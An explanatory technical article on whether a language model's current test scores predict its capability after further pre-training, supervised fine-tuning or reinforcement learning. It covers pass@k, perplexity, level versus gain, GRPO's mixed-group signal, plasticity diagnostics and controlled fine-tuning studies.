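# Whether tested performance predicts how far a model's capability rises under further training

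## What is measured, what is predicted and how a forecast is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train these models in stages and test them along the way on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming. A test score describes the model at the time of the test, but developers and safety evaluators often also want to know how the same model will score after more training. How well a test score predicts this depends a good deal on exactly what the forecaster wants to predict.

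### The stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains a network with random initial settings to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions. *No Second Run* (2026), a technical report from the groups SII and Xinxu AI, documents one such run, which lasted three months and used 11.8 trillion tokens.

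Everything after pre-training is post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, fit human preferences and reason through complex tasks. For reasoning models it usually has two main steps, according to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on worked examples of the output the developer wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. These steps can be small compared with pre-training. *No Second Run* applies SFT to its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) using 6.33 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pre-training text.

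What "further training" means depends on the model's stage. For a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training, it can mean more text. For a base model, it means SFT, RL or both. For a model that has already had SFT, it usually means RL, though it can also mean more SFT, with new examples or more passes over the old ones. A forecast may also skip a stage, since someone with a partly pre-trained model may care much more about how capable it would be after SFT than about its base score at the end of pre-training.

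A test on an existing model cannot account for the data and design of its successor. The *No Second Run* team trained two pilot models before the main one and compared all three after one trillion training tokens each. The average over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 for the first pilot, 51.96 for the second and 56.83 for the main run. Since the amount of training was the same, the differences came from changes to data, settings and code. The team made these changes together and did not try to separate their effects.

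A forecast of which problems one model will improve on may not hold for another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured which mathematics problems two base models of 1.5 billion parameters each got better at after post-training. Separate training runs on the same base model led to gains on much the same problems. Between the two base models, however, the gains correlated at only 0.25 on 152 problems that both could sometimes solve. Because the paper compared only two small models, this result is little evidence about large ones.

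### Demonstrated and attainable capability

Demonstrated capability is what a model has been shown to do in a given test, under stated prompts and sampling limits. The definition includes these conditions because changing them can change the score. *No Second Run* scores the same checkpoint on the same benchmark in several ways (by the likelihood of the right answer, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and with none) and finds that which method gives the highest score changes during training. It therefore uses the highest score for each benchmark. This is a fairer measure than any single method gives, but it still measures only the model's current capability.

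Attainable capability is the best performance a model could reach after a stated amount and kind of further training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, gives an old but clear example. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none when given one attempt at each. Fine-tuning on public Python code raised the figure to 28.8%, and further fine-tuning on correct, self-contained functions raised it to 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, this last model produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them. A claim about what the 12-billion-parameter model could do therefore needs to specify the training and the number of attempts.

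The budget can even decide which of two models looks better. For most of the models it fine-tuned, the *No Second Run* team found that the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the fine-tuning data:

score after N units of data = starting score + slope × log₁₀(N / N₀)

N₀ is the amount of data at the first checkpoint tested after fine-tuning begins, the starting score is the result at that checkpoint, and the slope is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in data. Suppose one model starts at 40 with a slope of 5, and another starts at 30 with a slope of 12. At ten times N₀ they score 45 and 42, and at a hundred times N₀ they score 50 and 54. Which model has the higher attainable capability therefore depends on the data budget.

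Nobody observes attainable capability directly either, because it is the best result over every run that the stated method and budget allow, and a developer carries out only a few of those. Each finished run sets a lower bound on it. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) also notes that careless fine-tuning can leave a model worse than it was.

### Pass@k and perplexity

The simplest test score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The two can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solves in a single attempt with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for an average pass@1 of about 0.36. With 100 independent attempts, the model is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has about a 0.39 chance of solving the third,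 so the average pass@100 is about 0.80.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw more attempts than they need. Let n be the number of attempts at a problem, at least as large as k, and c the number that were correct. The estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, 56 of them contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. The shortcut in effect lets the same failed attempt turn up twice in one group, and on average it comes out too low.

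The formula assumes independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using n for the number of test cases run on one program, because the result then describes the test suite. Scores also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For a model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found the best temperature to be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since many attempts help only if they differ.

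Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, so the model does not have to attempt any tasks. The tester records the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities and exponentiates the result. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

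Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing a model's total log loss on the text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes. A model with a perplexity of 4 on tokens four bytes long and a model with a perplexity of 2 on tokens two bytes long both score half a bit per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

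Measures of this kind appeal to forecasters because they work on a model that cannot yet perform the task. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from NVIDIA, reports that base models score close to zero on full software-repair tasks however many attempts they get, because they fail to operate the tools. Those scores therefore cannot be used to rank the models. Likelihoods still differ between models, but this does not show that the differences predict anything about training. Li and colleagues consider both perplexity and multiple-choice knowledge tests poor guides to how a base model will handle open-ended tasks after post-training.

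### Scoring a forecast

Once training is over, the forecaster can compare predictions with results. Rank correlation asks only about order. Spearman's version replaces every score with its rank and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If d is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank, there are n items and no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

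Only the order of the models matters when choosing a checkpoint, so a forecast can be scored by Spearman's rank correlation. This score is coarse when there are few models. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5 with three models, but only by about 0.01 with ten. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave four base models the same SFT and found their order unchanged, a correlation of 1.0. The paper treats this only as a consistency check, which is reasonable because four models in random order would match a given ranking one time in 24.

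R², the coefficient of determination, measures the size of a forecast's errors relative to those of a baseline that predicts the average result for every model. It is one minus the forecast's sum of squared errors divided by the baseline's. A value of 1 means no error, and 0 means no better than the baseline. A line tends to fit the points used to produce it better than new ones, so a fair R² is calculated on new cases. Kang and colleagues fitted their line on a random half of their models, predicted the other half, and repeated this 100 times. On new cases, R² can fall below zero, which means the forecast did worse than the baseline.

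These scores also need a unit of analysis. Yu and colleagues rank models, while Duan ranks the problems that one model faces. A signal may rank models well and problems badly, or the reverse.

### Level and gain

A model's level is its score after further training, and its gain is that score minus its score before the training. Five invented models show how much level and gain can differ.

| Model | Score before | Level after | Gain | Share of the distance to 70 covered |
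|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| B | 30 | 55 | 25 | 62.5% |
| C | 40 | 58 | 18 | 60% |
| D | 50 | 62 | 12 | 60% |
| E | 60 | 66 | 6 | 60% |

The first test ranks the models in the order of their final levels, a rank correlation of 1, but in the reverse order of their gains, a rank correlation of −1. Someone who picks E because it will finish highest is therefore right, but someone who expects it to gain the most from training has picked the model that gains the least.

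A first score that ranks models in reverse order of gain can still help predict gain, provided the forecaster knows the order is reversed. A straight line through the five models predicts the level as 42.6 plus 0.39 times the first score, and the gain as 42.6 minus 0.61 times the first score. The two predictions have the same error for each model, never more than 0.7 points, because gain is the level minus the first score, which is already known. Clifton and Clifton (2019) make the same observation about medical trials in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*. Switching the outcome from final score to change lowers the coefficient on the first score by exactly one and alters nothing else in the regression.

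Predicting level instead of gain does change how impressive the forecast looks. If the first scores stay the same but the gains are 12, 9, 14, 8 and 12, almost unrelated to where each model began, the levels become 32, 39, 54, 58 and 72. A line predicting level from first score has an R² of 0.98, while a line predicting gain from first score has an R² below 0.01. The errors in points are again identical. R² is high for level because the models started far apart and stayed apart, and the high value provides practically no information about the effect of training.

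The same pattern appears in real data, in a milder form. Across mathematics problems, Duan found that the best signals available before training captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variation in final accuracy on the two base models, but only 0.30 and 0.24 of that in gain. (Explainable variation is measured against a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach given how closely separate runs agree.) Much of the literature reports level rather than gain. Li and colleagues, for example, define "post-training potential" as the order of base models by their score after post-training, which would rank E first even though the name suggests room to grow.

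The upper limit of a test can produce the pattern in the table even if all the models learn equally well. If the highest realistic score is 70, E can gain at most 10 points and A can gain 50. The last column shows that all five models gained about the same share of the points available to them. The highest realistic score on a test marked out of 100 can be well below 100 if some of the official answers are wrong. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 multiple-choice questions from an existing software benchmark and judged 43.2% of them invalid because the official answer was not the single correct one.

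There is also an arithmetic reason for the negative correlation between first score and gain. Clifton and Clifton show that this correlation is positive only if r, the correlation between first and final scores, is larger than the standard deviation of the first scores divided by that of the final scores. In the table, the standard deviation falls from 15.8 to 6.2, so the ratio is about 2.6. Since r cannot exceed 1, the correlation between first score and gain had to be negative.

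Noise in the first test adds to this. A model whose first score is too high by chance then seems to gain too little, and *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* shows that such errors bias the relation between first score and gain downwards. On a test of 164 questions, a model that truly solves half of them typically scores about four percentage points away from its true score by chance. Testing the starting model again with fresh samples helps, and Duan repeats the main comparisons this way.

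Some negative relations between starting score and gain may still be real. Stroke researchers have argued for years over a rule that most patients recover about 70% of the movement they could regain, so that the worst affected improve most. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, accept that a correlation between starting point and change proves little on its own, but point out that if patients' scores really do become less spread out, something must cause it. The cause could be proportional recovery, a ceiling on the scale, or a non-linear scale, for instance one on which the same real improvement earns fewer points near the top. They compare these explanations by how well each predicts the recovery of patients left out of the fit. With language models, a more direct check is to give the same models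 a harder test before and after training, one on which none of them scores near the top.

### Who needs the forecast

Developers need a forecast because they must choose before they pay for training. Yu and colleagues consider a developer who must pick one base checkpoint for expensive training as a coding agent, which calls for a forecast of the level each checkpoint would reach. Luo and colleagues consider a developer deciding whether to pay for a single fine-tuning run. That decision depends on the gain, since a high final score doesn't justify the expense if the model scored as high before the run. During pre-training, the developer must decide whether to continue. The *No Second Run* team warns that flat base scores can lead a developer to stop too early, while the model's performance after SFT is still improving.

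Evaluators who judge risk before training has ended need to predict the level a model will reach, in points. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 55 or more on a test of a dangerous skill. In the table, only E reaches 55 before training, but B, C and D also reach it afterwards. The first test ranked all five models correctly, yet an evaluator who relied on that ranking alone would have had no warning that three more models would need the safeguards.

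## Theory: why equal scores can hide unequal room to improve

Two models with the same test score can gain very different amounts from the same training. A test score is an average over problems, but reinforcement learning (RL) depends on which problems the model sometimes solves as well as how many it solves overall. Learning also depends on the network's internal state, so two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to training.

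### Why RL needs attempts that differ in reward

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

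Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the update. For a group of n attempts, c of them correct, it is

update = (√(c(n − c)) / n) × (average direction of the correct attempts − average direction of the incorrect ones),

where an attempt's direction is the change in the network's weights that would make that attempt more likely. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is, and 0 if none or all are. A single success in eight attempts therefore still gets two thirds of the largest possible multiplier. The formula leaves out the limits that practical versions of GRPO place on how far one step can move the model.

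If the attempts are independent and the model solves the problem with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to identify problems that are too easy or too hard to deserve much weight in GRPO.

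| Success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Groups without a signal are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain only successes or only failures. Drawing the groups from the recorded attempts instead changed the figure by less than two percentage points. Larger groups help, but hard problems need much larger ones. To get 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts and a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69.

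*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance, across checkpoints from two versions of GRPO. This fits the formula, but a stronger model also leaves fewer problems unsolved, so the correlation does not show that the missing signal from unsolved problems held the weaker checkpoints back.

### Two models that both score 10%

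Suppose Model A and Model B (unrelated to the five models in the earlier table) both have a pass@1 of 0.10. Model A always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, while Model B has a one-in-ten chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Their scores are the same with one attempt per problem, but with 64 attempts, Model A's score (pass@64) is still 0.10 and Model B's is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.999.

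Now a developer trains both models with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem. Every group from Model A contains either 16 successes or 16 failures, so Model A gets no direct learning signal and stays at 0.10. For Model B, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − 0.1¹⁶ − 0.9¹⁶, so about 81% of its groups provide a signal. Model B isn't guaranteed to improve, but every problem in the set can give it a signal.

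Real models fall between these extremes. A model that solves a fifth of the problems half the time and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 0.10. Its pass@64 is about 0.20, which is also the highest score it could reach if training helped only on problems it already sometimes solves. This suggests that pass@k could predict gains from RL, and researchers have since tested this in controlled experiments.

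Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove the general rule. Among models with the same average success rate, the share of groups without a signal is lowest when every problem has the same success rate, and greater unevenness raises it. Groups of two show this most simply. The chance of a mixed pair is 2p(1 − p), and its average over all problems is

2 × (m(1 − m) − v),

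where m is the average success rate and v is the variance of the success rates across problems. For both models m(1 − m) is 0.09. Model B has no variance, so 18% of its pairs are mixed. Model A has a variance of 0.09, the most that an average of 0.10 allows, so none of its pairs are.

Nie and colleagues also measured the unevenness in a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, at the start of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report that it never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. These figures probably overstate the unevenness, because they match what two attempts per problem would produce, and a model that fails twice may still succeed on the tenth attempt. Their log of 800 groups of four attempts from one training run is better evidence. In that log, 69% of the groups had no signal, compared with the 32% expected if every problem had a success rate of 25%,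 close to the model's starting score.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that an answer earns full reward or none. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also shows, and attempts can differ in reward even if none is fully correct. Suppose a programming task awards a program a tenth of a point for each of ten tests it passes. If four programs pass 0, 1, 1 and 3 tests, GRPO reinforces the last one, even though all four fail the task. Model A could then start learning from problems it has never solved, provided that programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution.

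The example also treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can change the success rate on another. This does not help Model A as defined, because none of its problems produces an update. But if even a few of them had mixed results, learning on those might make the model succeed occasionally on others, which would then produce mixed groups too. How far this spreads depends on how much the problems have in common, which the mixed-group formula does not account for.

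A high pass@64 can also come from guessing. Luo, Liu and colleagues note that models sometimes reach correct answers to multiple-choice questions through faulty reasoning. A model that picks at random among ten options would get the same results as Model B, a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@64 of 0.999, without knowing anything about the subject. Most of its groups would be mixed, but the updates would reward lucky guesses. A high pass@64 is therefore evidence of room to improve only if correct answers are hard to reach by chance.

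Finally, a group in which every attempt fails gives no signal only when the training rule compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Nie and colleagues tested a simpler rule that gives every correct attempt +1 and every incorrect attempt −1. When a whole group fails, this rule makes all those answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers, some of which may be correct. They prove that, on average, the update from such groups raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. The proof requires a success rate above zero, and the effect shrinks towards zero as the success rate does. The rule would therefore do nothing for the problems that Model A never solves.

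### The base-model barrier

A theorem in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) makes the contrast between the two models more precise. The theorem concerns how many checked answers an RL algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy from a given base model. It applies to a simplified language model that writes answers of N tokens, choosing each from V options. Training changes only the network's last layer, so the features it computes from the text stay fixed. Each question has exactly one correct sequence of tokens. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the last layer scores every correct next token above its rivals by at least a fixed margin γ, as long as the tokens before it are correct.

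With an outcome reward, the check looks only at the finished answer and accepts or rejects it. If the base model already gives the correct answer with probability α, RL can raise that probability to 1 − ε using roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

checked answers, leaving out logarithmic factors. When α is 0.1, the first term is only 10. But a model that chooses its tokens uniformly at random finds the correct answer with probability 1/Vᴺ. With ten options per token and answers of 20 tokens, that is one chance in 10²⁰. If the base model does no better than this on some question, RL may need a number of checked answers that grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

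For a whole test, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile as the base model's lowest chance of answering any question correctly, after setting aside the share ε of questions where that chance is worst. The number of checked answers needed to bring the average error below ε is roughly proportional to one divided by this quantile. The quantile is 0.1 for Model B at every target error, but it is zero for Model A at any target below 90%, so Model A can find the missing answers only by blind search. Both models have the same average success rate, so the average cannot be used to tell which one faces this barrier.

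The paper also proves that no algorithm avoids the barrier in general. For some base models and sets of questions, every method that learns from outcome rewards needs about as many checked answers as the paper's own method. Better pre-training does not remove the barrier either. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few examples to reach error ε without RL does no better than random guessing on the hardest questions, while one trained on clearly more examples than that has already reached error ε.

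With process rewards, the check judges the answer after every token, so the model can find the first correct token, keep it and move on to the second. The work required in the worst case then grows with N × V instead of Vᴺ, which in the example above means 200 instead of 10²⁰. The base model needs a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning, rather than the whole answer. The theorem assumes that the check is always right, and building such a check for open-ended reasoning may be much harder than checking a final answer.

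The paper illustrates both cases with an artificial task that has 32 types of question and answers of 128 tokens. On four of the types, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Under outcome rewards, these four stayed near zero through 4,000 training steps while other types improved. Progress on the easier types did not carry over to the four hardest, even though all 32 shared the same weights. Under process rewards, the average for those four rose.

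It is unclear how much of this applies to real language models. Their training changes the features as well as the last layer, so learning on one problem could transfer to others more easily. They can also write a correct solution in many ways, and sampling is much more likely to find one of these than a single permitted sequence. The impossibility results describe the worst case, so they do not show that any particular model has reached a barrier. Whether RL takes real models beyond what their base models can already do is a separate question, which researchers study by drawing many samples from the models before and after RL.

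### Plasticity

A network can also learn less readily after long training on earlier tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. Overtraining in language models, where more pre-training leads to worse results after fine-tuning, may be a related problem.

A test of a model's answers can miss such differences completely. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second weight. It multiplies every positive input by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 0.25 and 24, so the two versions would score the same on any test. But a small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first version and about 576 for the second, so the same step has about 44 times as much effect on the second version.

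Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, confirmed that such rescaling affects learning in larger networks. They rescaled a quarter of the units in each hidden layer without changing the network's outputs, then trained copies of the network on new tasks. The more strongly they rescaled the units, the more the copies' learning differed from the original's.

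Researchers have looked for measurements of a network's internal state that would reveal its plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, test several of them against the gain from further training, which they define as

gain = (loss before − average loss after a set number of steps) / loss before.

The loss measures the network's error on the new task. Dividing the drop in loss by the loss before training gives the fraction of the error that training removed, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 counts the same as a fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

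One common diagnostic is the rank of the network's representations, which roughly counts the independent patterns of internal activity that different inputs produce. A high rank should mean that the network can still tell inputs apart and learn new distinctions. Wang and colleagues construct a network for which this inference fails. With 100 inputs, its effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100. The new task requires an output of +1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The network's internal activity is identical for the two inputs that need different nonzero outputs, so their gradients on the output weights cancel exactly. The output weights all start at zero, so the earlier layer receives no gradient either. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, whatever the learning rate. A wide enough network with random weights would, with high probability, remove nearly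 all of the error on the same task in a single step.

The paper builds a similar case for classification, and in both cases the rank of the neural tangent kernel is also high. This second diagnostic roughly counts the independent ways small changes to the weights could alter the outputs. The paper presents these networks as deliberately artificial, so the cases do not show how often the diagnostics fail in practice, but they do show why failure is possible. Both diagnostics depend on the inputs and the network, not on the correct answers, so they cannot detect that the one distinction the new task requires is missing.

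Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which does use the correct answers. It is the product of two quantities:

strength = |g|² / L

reliability = |g|² / (|g|² + noise)

L is the loss on the new task, g is the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the loss fastest), and the noise is how much the gradient varies between small batches of examples. Suppose |g|² is 0.04, the loss is 0.5 and the noise is 0.12. Strength is 0.08, reliability is 0.25 and optimization readiness is 0.02. If the gradient changes gradually enough with the weights and the learning rate is suitable, the expected gain from one training step is at least a fixed multiple of optimization readiness.

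The test of the measure used checkpoints saved from small networks during long training on changing tasks, and counted how often each diagnostic put a pair of checkpoints in the right order of gain. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the gain after 100 steps, optimization readiness was right for 97.7% of pairs on a regression task and 89.9% on an image task, compared with 77.9% and 87.3% for the best other diagnostic. The advantage on the image task is small, and it disappeared in some comparisons when optimization readiness was calculated from a small sample of the data. The good results for a single step are also less surprising than they look, because the measure is calculated from the same gradients that the step follows. The regression network had only two hidden layers of five units, and these results don't show whether the measure would predict how much a large language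 model gains from months of training.

### When training history helps

If two networks with equal scores can differ internally, a record of how each was trained might help predict what it will learn next. Hofmann and Mäder trained small networks on 12 tasks that were repetitive, varied or in conflict with one another, and then trained all of them on the same further task. At several points they trained a copy of each network for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how much its loss fell. They then compared how well they could predict this fall from 748 measurements of the network's current state, with and without a short summary of its training history.

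Adding the history made the forecast error 21% larger, with a 90% interval from 92% larger to 8% smaller. The history model had overfitted its 24 training histories. A simpler version, less prone to overfitting, did about as well as the current state alone. The comparison used only six test histories, so it can rule out only a large benefit. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take an estimated 200 or more test histories.

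Training history did help with a more distant target. In a second study, Hofmann and Mäder trained 1,560 small networks for up to 240 passes through the data and tried to predict each one's final error. After 12 passes, forecasts that used the training history had 30% lower error than forecasts that took the current error as the final one. The advantage was 21% after 24 passes and almost gone after 48. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history is useful only while a network's current state does not yet reflect the forecast's target. They reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and they make no claim about large models.

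### Kinds of forecast failure

Forecasts of later capability can go wrong in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one has happened.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reversed order | The models or problems with the highest predictions get the lowest results |
| Right order, wrong amount | The forecast ranks the models correctly but misses their levels or gains by many points |
| False plateau | The score stops rising and seems to have reached its limit, but longer or different training raises it |
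| Sudden rise from near zero | A score near zero gives no warning of a large later gain |
| Apparent gain from test format | The score rises because the model learns to give answers in the form that the test accepts, while the skill itself changes little |
| Predictor that does not carry over | A predictor works for one base model and fails for another |

If a measure tends to predict the opposite of what happens, as first scores do with gains, a forecaster can reverse its predictions, but this helps only if the pattern holds in new cases. Wang and colleagues tested diagnostics including the share of a network's units that are active. On the image task, this share ordered only 35% of pairs correctly by their gain after one step, so predicting the opposite would have been right for about 65%. On the regression task, it ordered 67% of pairs correctly, so reversing it would have made the forecast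 worse.

Ranking models correctly but misjudging how much they will improve matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. In the earlier safeguards example, the ranking was correct but did not show that three more models would reach 55 points.

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and found what looks like a false plateau. With four attempts per problem, standard GRPO raised the score only from 25.5% to 28.4%, and a developer might have concluded that the model had little left to gain. But the score reached 81.7% with eight attempts, and 73.8% with four attempts and the simpler +1/−1 rule. The runs with eight attempts also used a different limit on answer length and combined more data in each update, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

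Part of the improvement may also come from the test's format. The same untrained model scored 81.4% on 200 GSM8K questions when its answers were sampled at random and could run up to 512 tokens. The main test used the model's most likely answer and took the final number from after a particular marker. The model could apparently solve most of the problems before RL, and much of its training may have taught it to give answers in a form the main test could score. Under the looser conditions, the +1/−1 rule raised pass@1 from 81.4% to 93.2%, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 48 on the main test.

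The mixed-group formula suggests one way that a score could rise suddenly from near zero. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that solves every problem 0.1% of the time gets mixed groups on only 1.6% of problems. If its success rate rises to 1%, that share rises to 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. Each improvement makes the next one easier to learn, so the score could stay close to zero for much of the training and then climb quickly, which a forecaster would miss by extending the flat part of the curve.

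In further experiments by Nie and colleagues, models with lower starting scores gained more in three cases, but the pattern failed in a fourth. With the +1/−1 rule, a model that started at 70.4% on GSM8K gained 11.3 points, one that started at 57.5% gained 17.6, and the 9-billion-parameter model that started at 25.5% gained 48.3. Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model that started at 17.4%, gained nothing. Nie and colleagues think that it almost never solved most of the problems and so had too little to learn from in 200 steps.

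## Controlled experiments with supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether a base model's score predicts the result of SFT by training several versions of a model that differ in known ways, fine-tuning them all on the same examples and comparing the results. Two such studies from 2025 found that common measures of a base model can rank the versions differently from how they rank after fine-tuning. Later work suggests that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, partly explains this.

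### Fifty versions of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter language model in 50 different ways, each time on 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in training objective, mix of text sources, document filtering and learning rate. The team then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of tasks: commonsense reasoning, questions that come with a retrieved document, and closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory.

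Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the study used measurements from before fine-tuning to predict which model would score higher afterwards. The measurements were ordinary perplexity, gap perplexity (how well a model restores passages deleted from a text) and a few-shot score (using prompts that include a few solved examples) on each family of tasks. The last row of the table is for a classifier that combines all five measurements.

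| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Gap perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score, closed-book | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Trained classifier, on new models | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

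Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance on all three families, meaning that the model that predicted text better usually scored lower after fine-tuning. Few-shot scores did better, but unevenly. The closed-book score was right less than half the time even for closed-book questions, while the score with documents was right for 70% of those pairs. Testing a model on the same kind of task it will later train on therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

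The study's appendix gives scores for every version, and some versions changed rank after fine-tuning. One version, trained only to fill gaps in text, rose from a few-shot commonsense score of 56.5 to 75.3 after fine-tuning. Another, trained to predict the next token, rose from 61.6 to 69.8. The first gained about 19 points and the second about 8, which turned a five-point deficit for the first into a lead of more than five points. Some of the difference in gain may come from the test format. Zeng and colleagues tried to predict only the score after fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures do not show how well any measurement predicts gain.

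The classifier, a set of decision trees, learned from pairs among 30 of the models and predicted the order of the other 20. The team repeated this with 20 random splits. On the same held-out models, the few-shot score with documents was right for 68.7%, 72.4% and 68.3% of pairs, so the classifier improved on it by about seven points for two families of tasks and hardly at all for the third. The classifier also needs the fine-tuning results of 30 models for training. A developer could avoid some of that fine-tuning by training the classifier on one family of tasks and applying it to another, where it was still right for 71% to 73% of pairs.

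Accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the two models were after fine-tuning. The classifier and the few-shot score with documents were right about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. Ordinary perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew. The average accuracy of about 75% is therefore specific to this collection of models, and a developer choosing among very similar checkpoints should expect lower accuracy. The classifier was more useful for making a shortlist, since the best model was always in its top seven for commonsense reasoning and questions with documents, and in its top eight for closed-book questions.

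### Perplexity when the objective stays the same

The poor result for perplexity could come from comparing models with different training objectives. A model trained to fill gaps is likely to be worse at predicting the next token, so its perplexity will tend to be worse even if it has learned just as much. A fairer test compares versions that share an objective and differ only in their data.

The appendix includes two groups of six such models, one trained to predict the next token and one trained to continue a given opening. On commonsense reasoning, the model with lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in 5 of 15 pairs in the first group and 5 of 13 in the second, which excludes two near-ties. The combined 36% is close to the 33% for the full set, so different training objectives cannot fully explain the result. The evidence is thin, because the pairs come from only 12 models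 and a single model accounts for five of the eight errors in the second group. The differences after fine-tuning were also small, at most 2.4 points, and the few-shot score with documents correctly predicted the better model in only 17 of the same 28 pairs.

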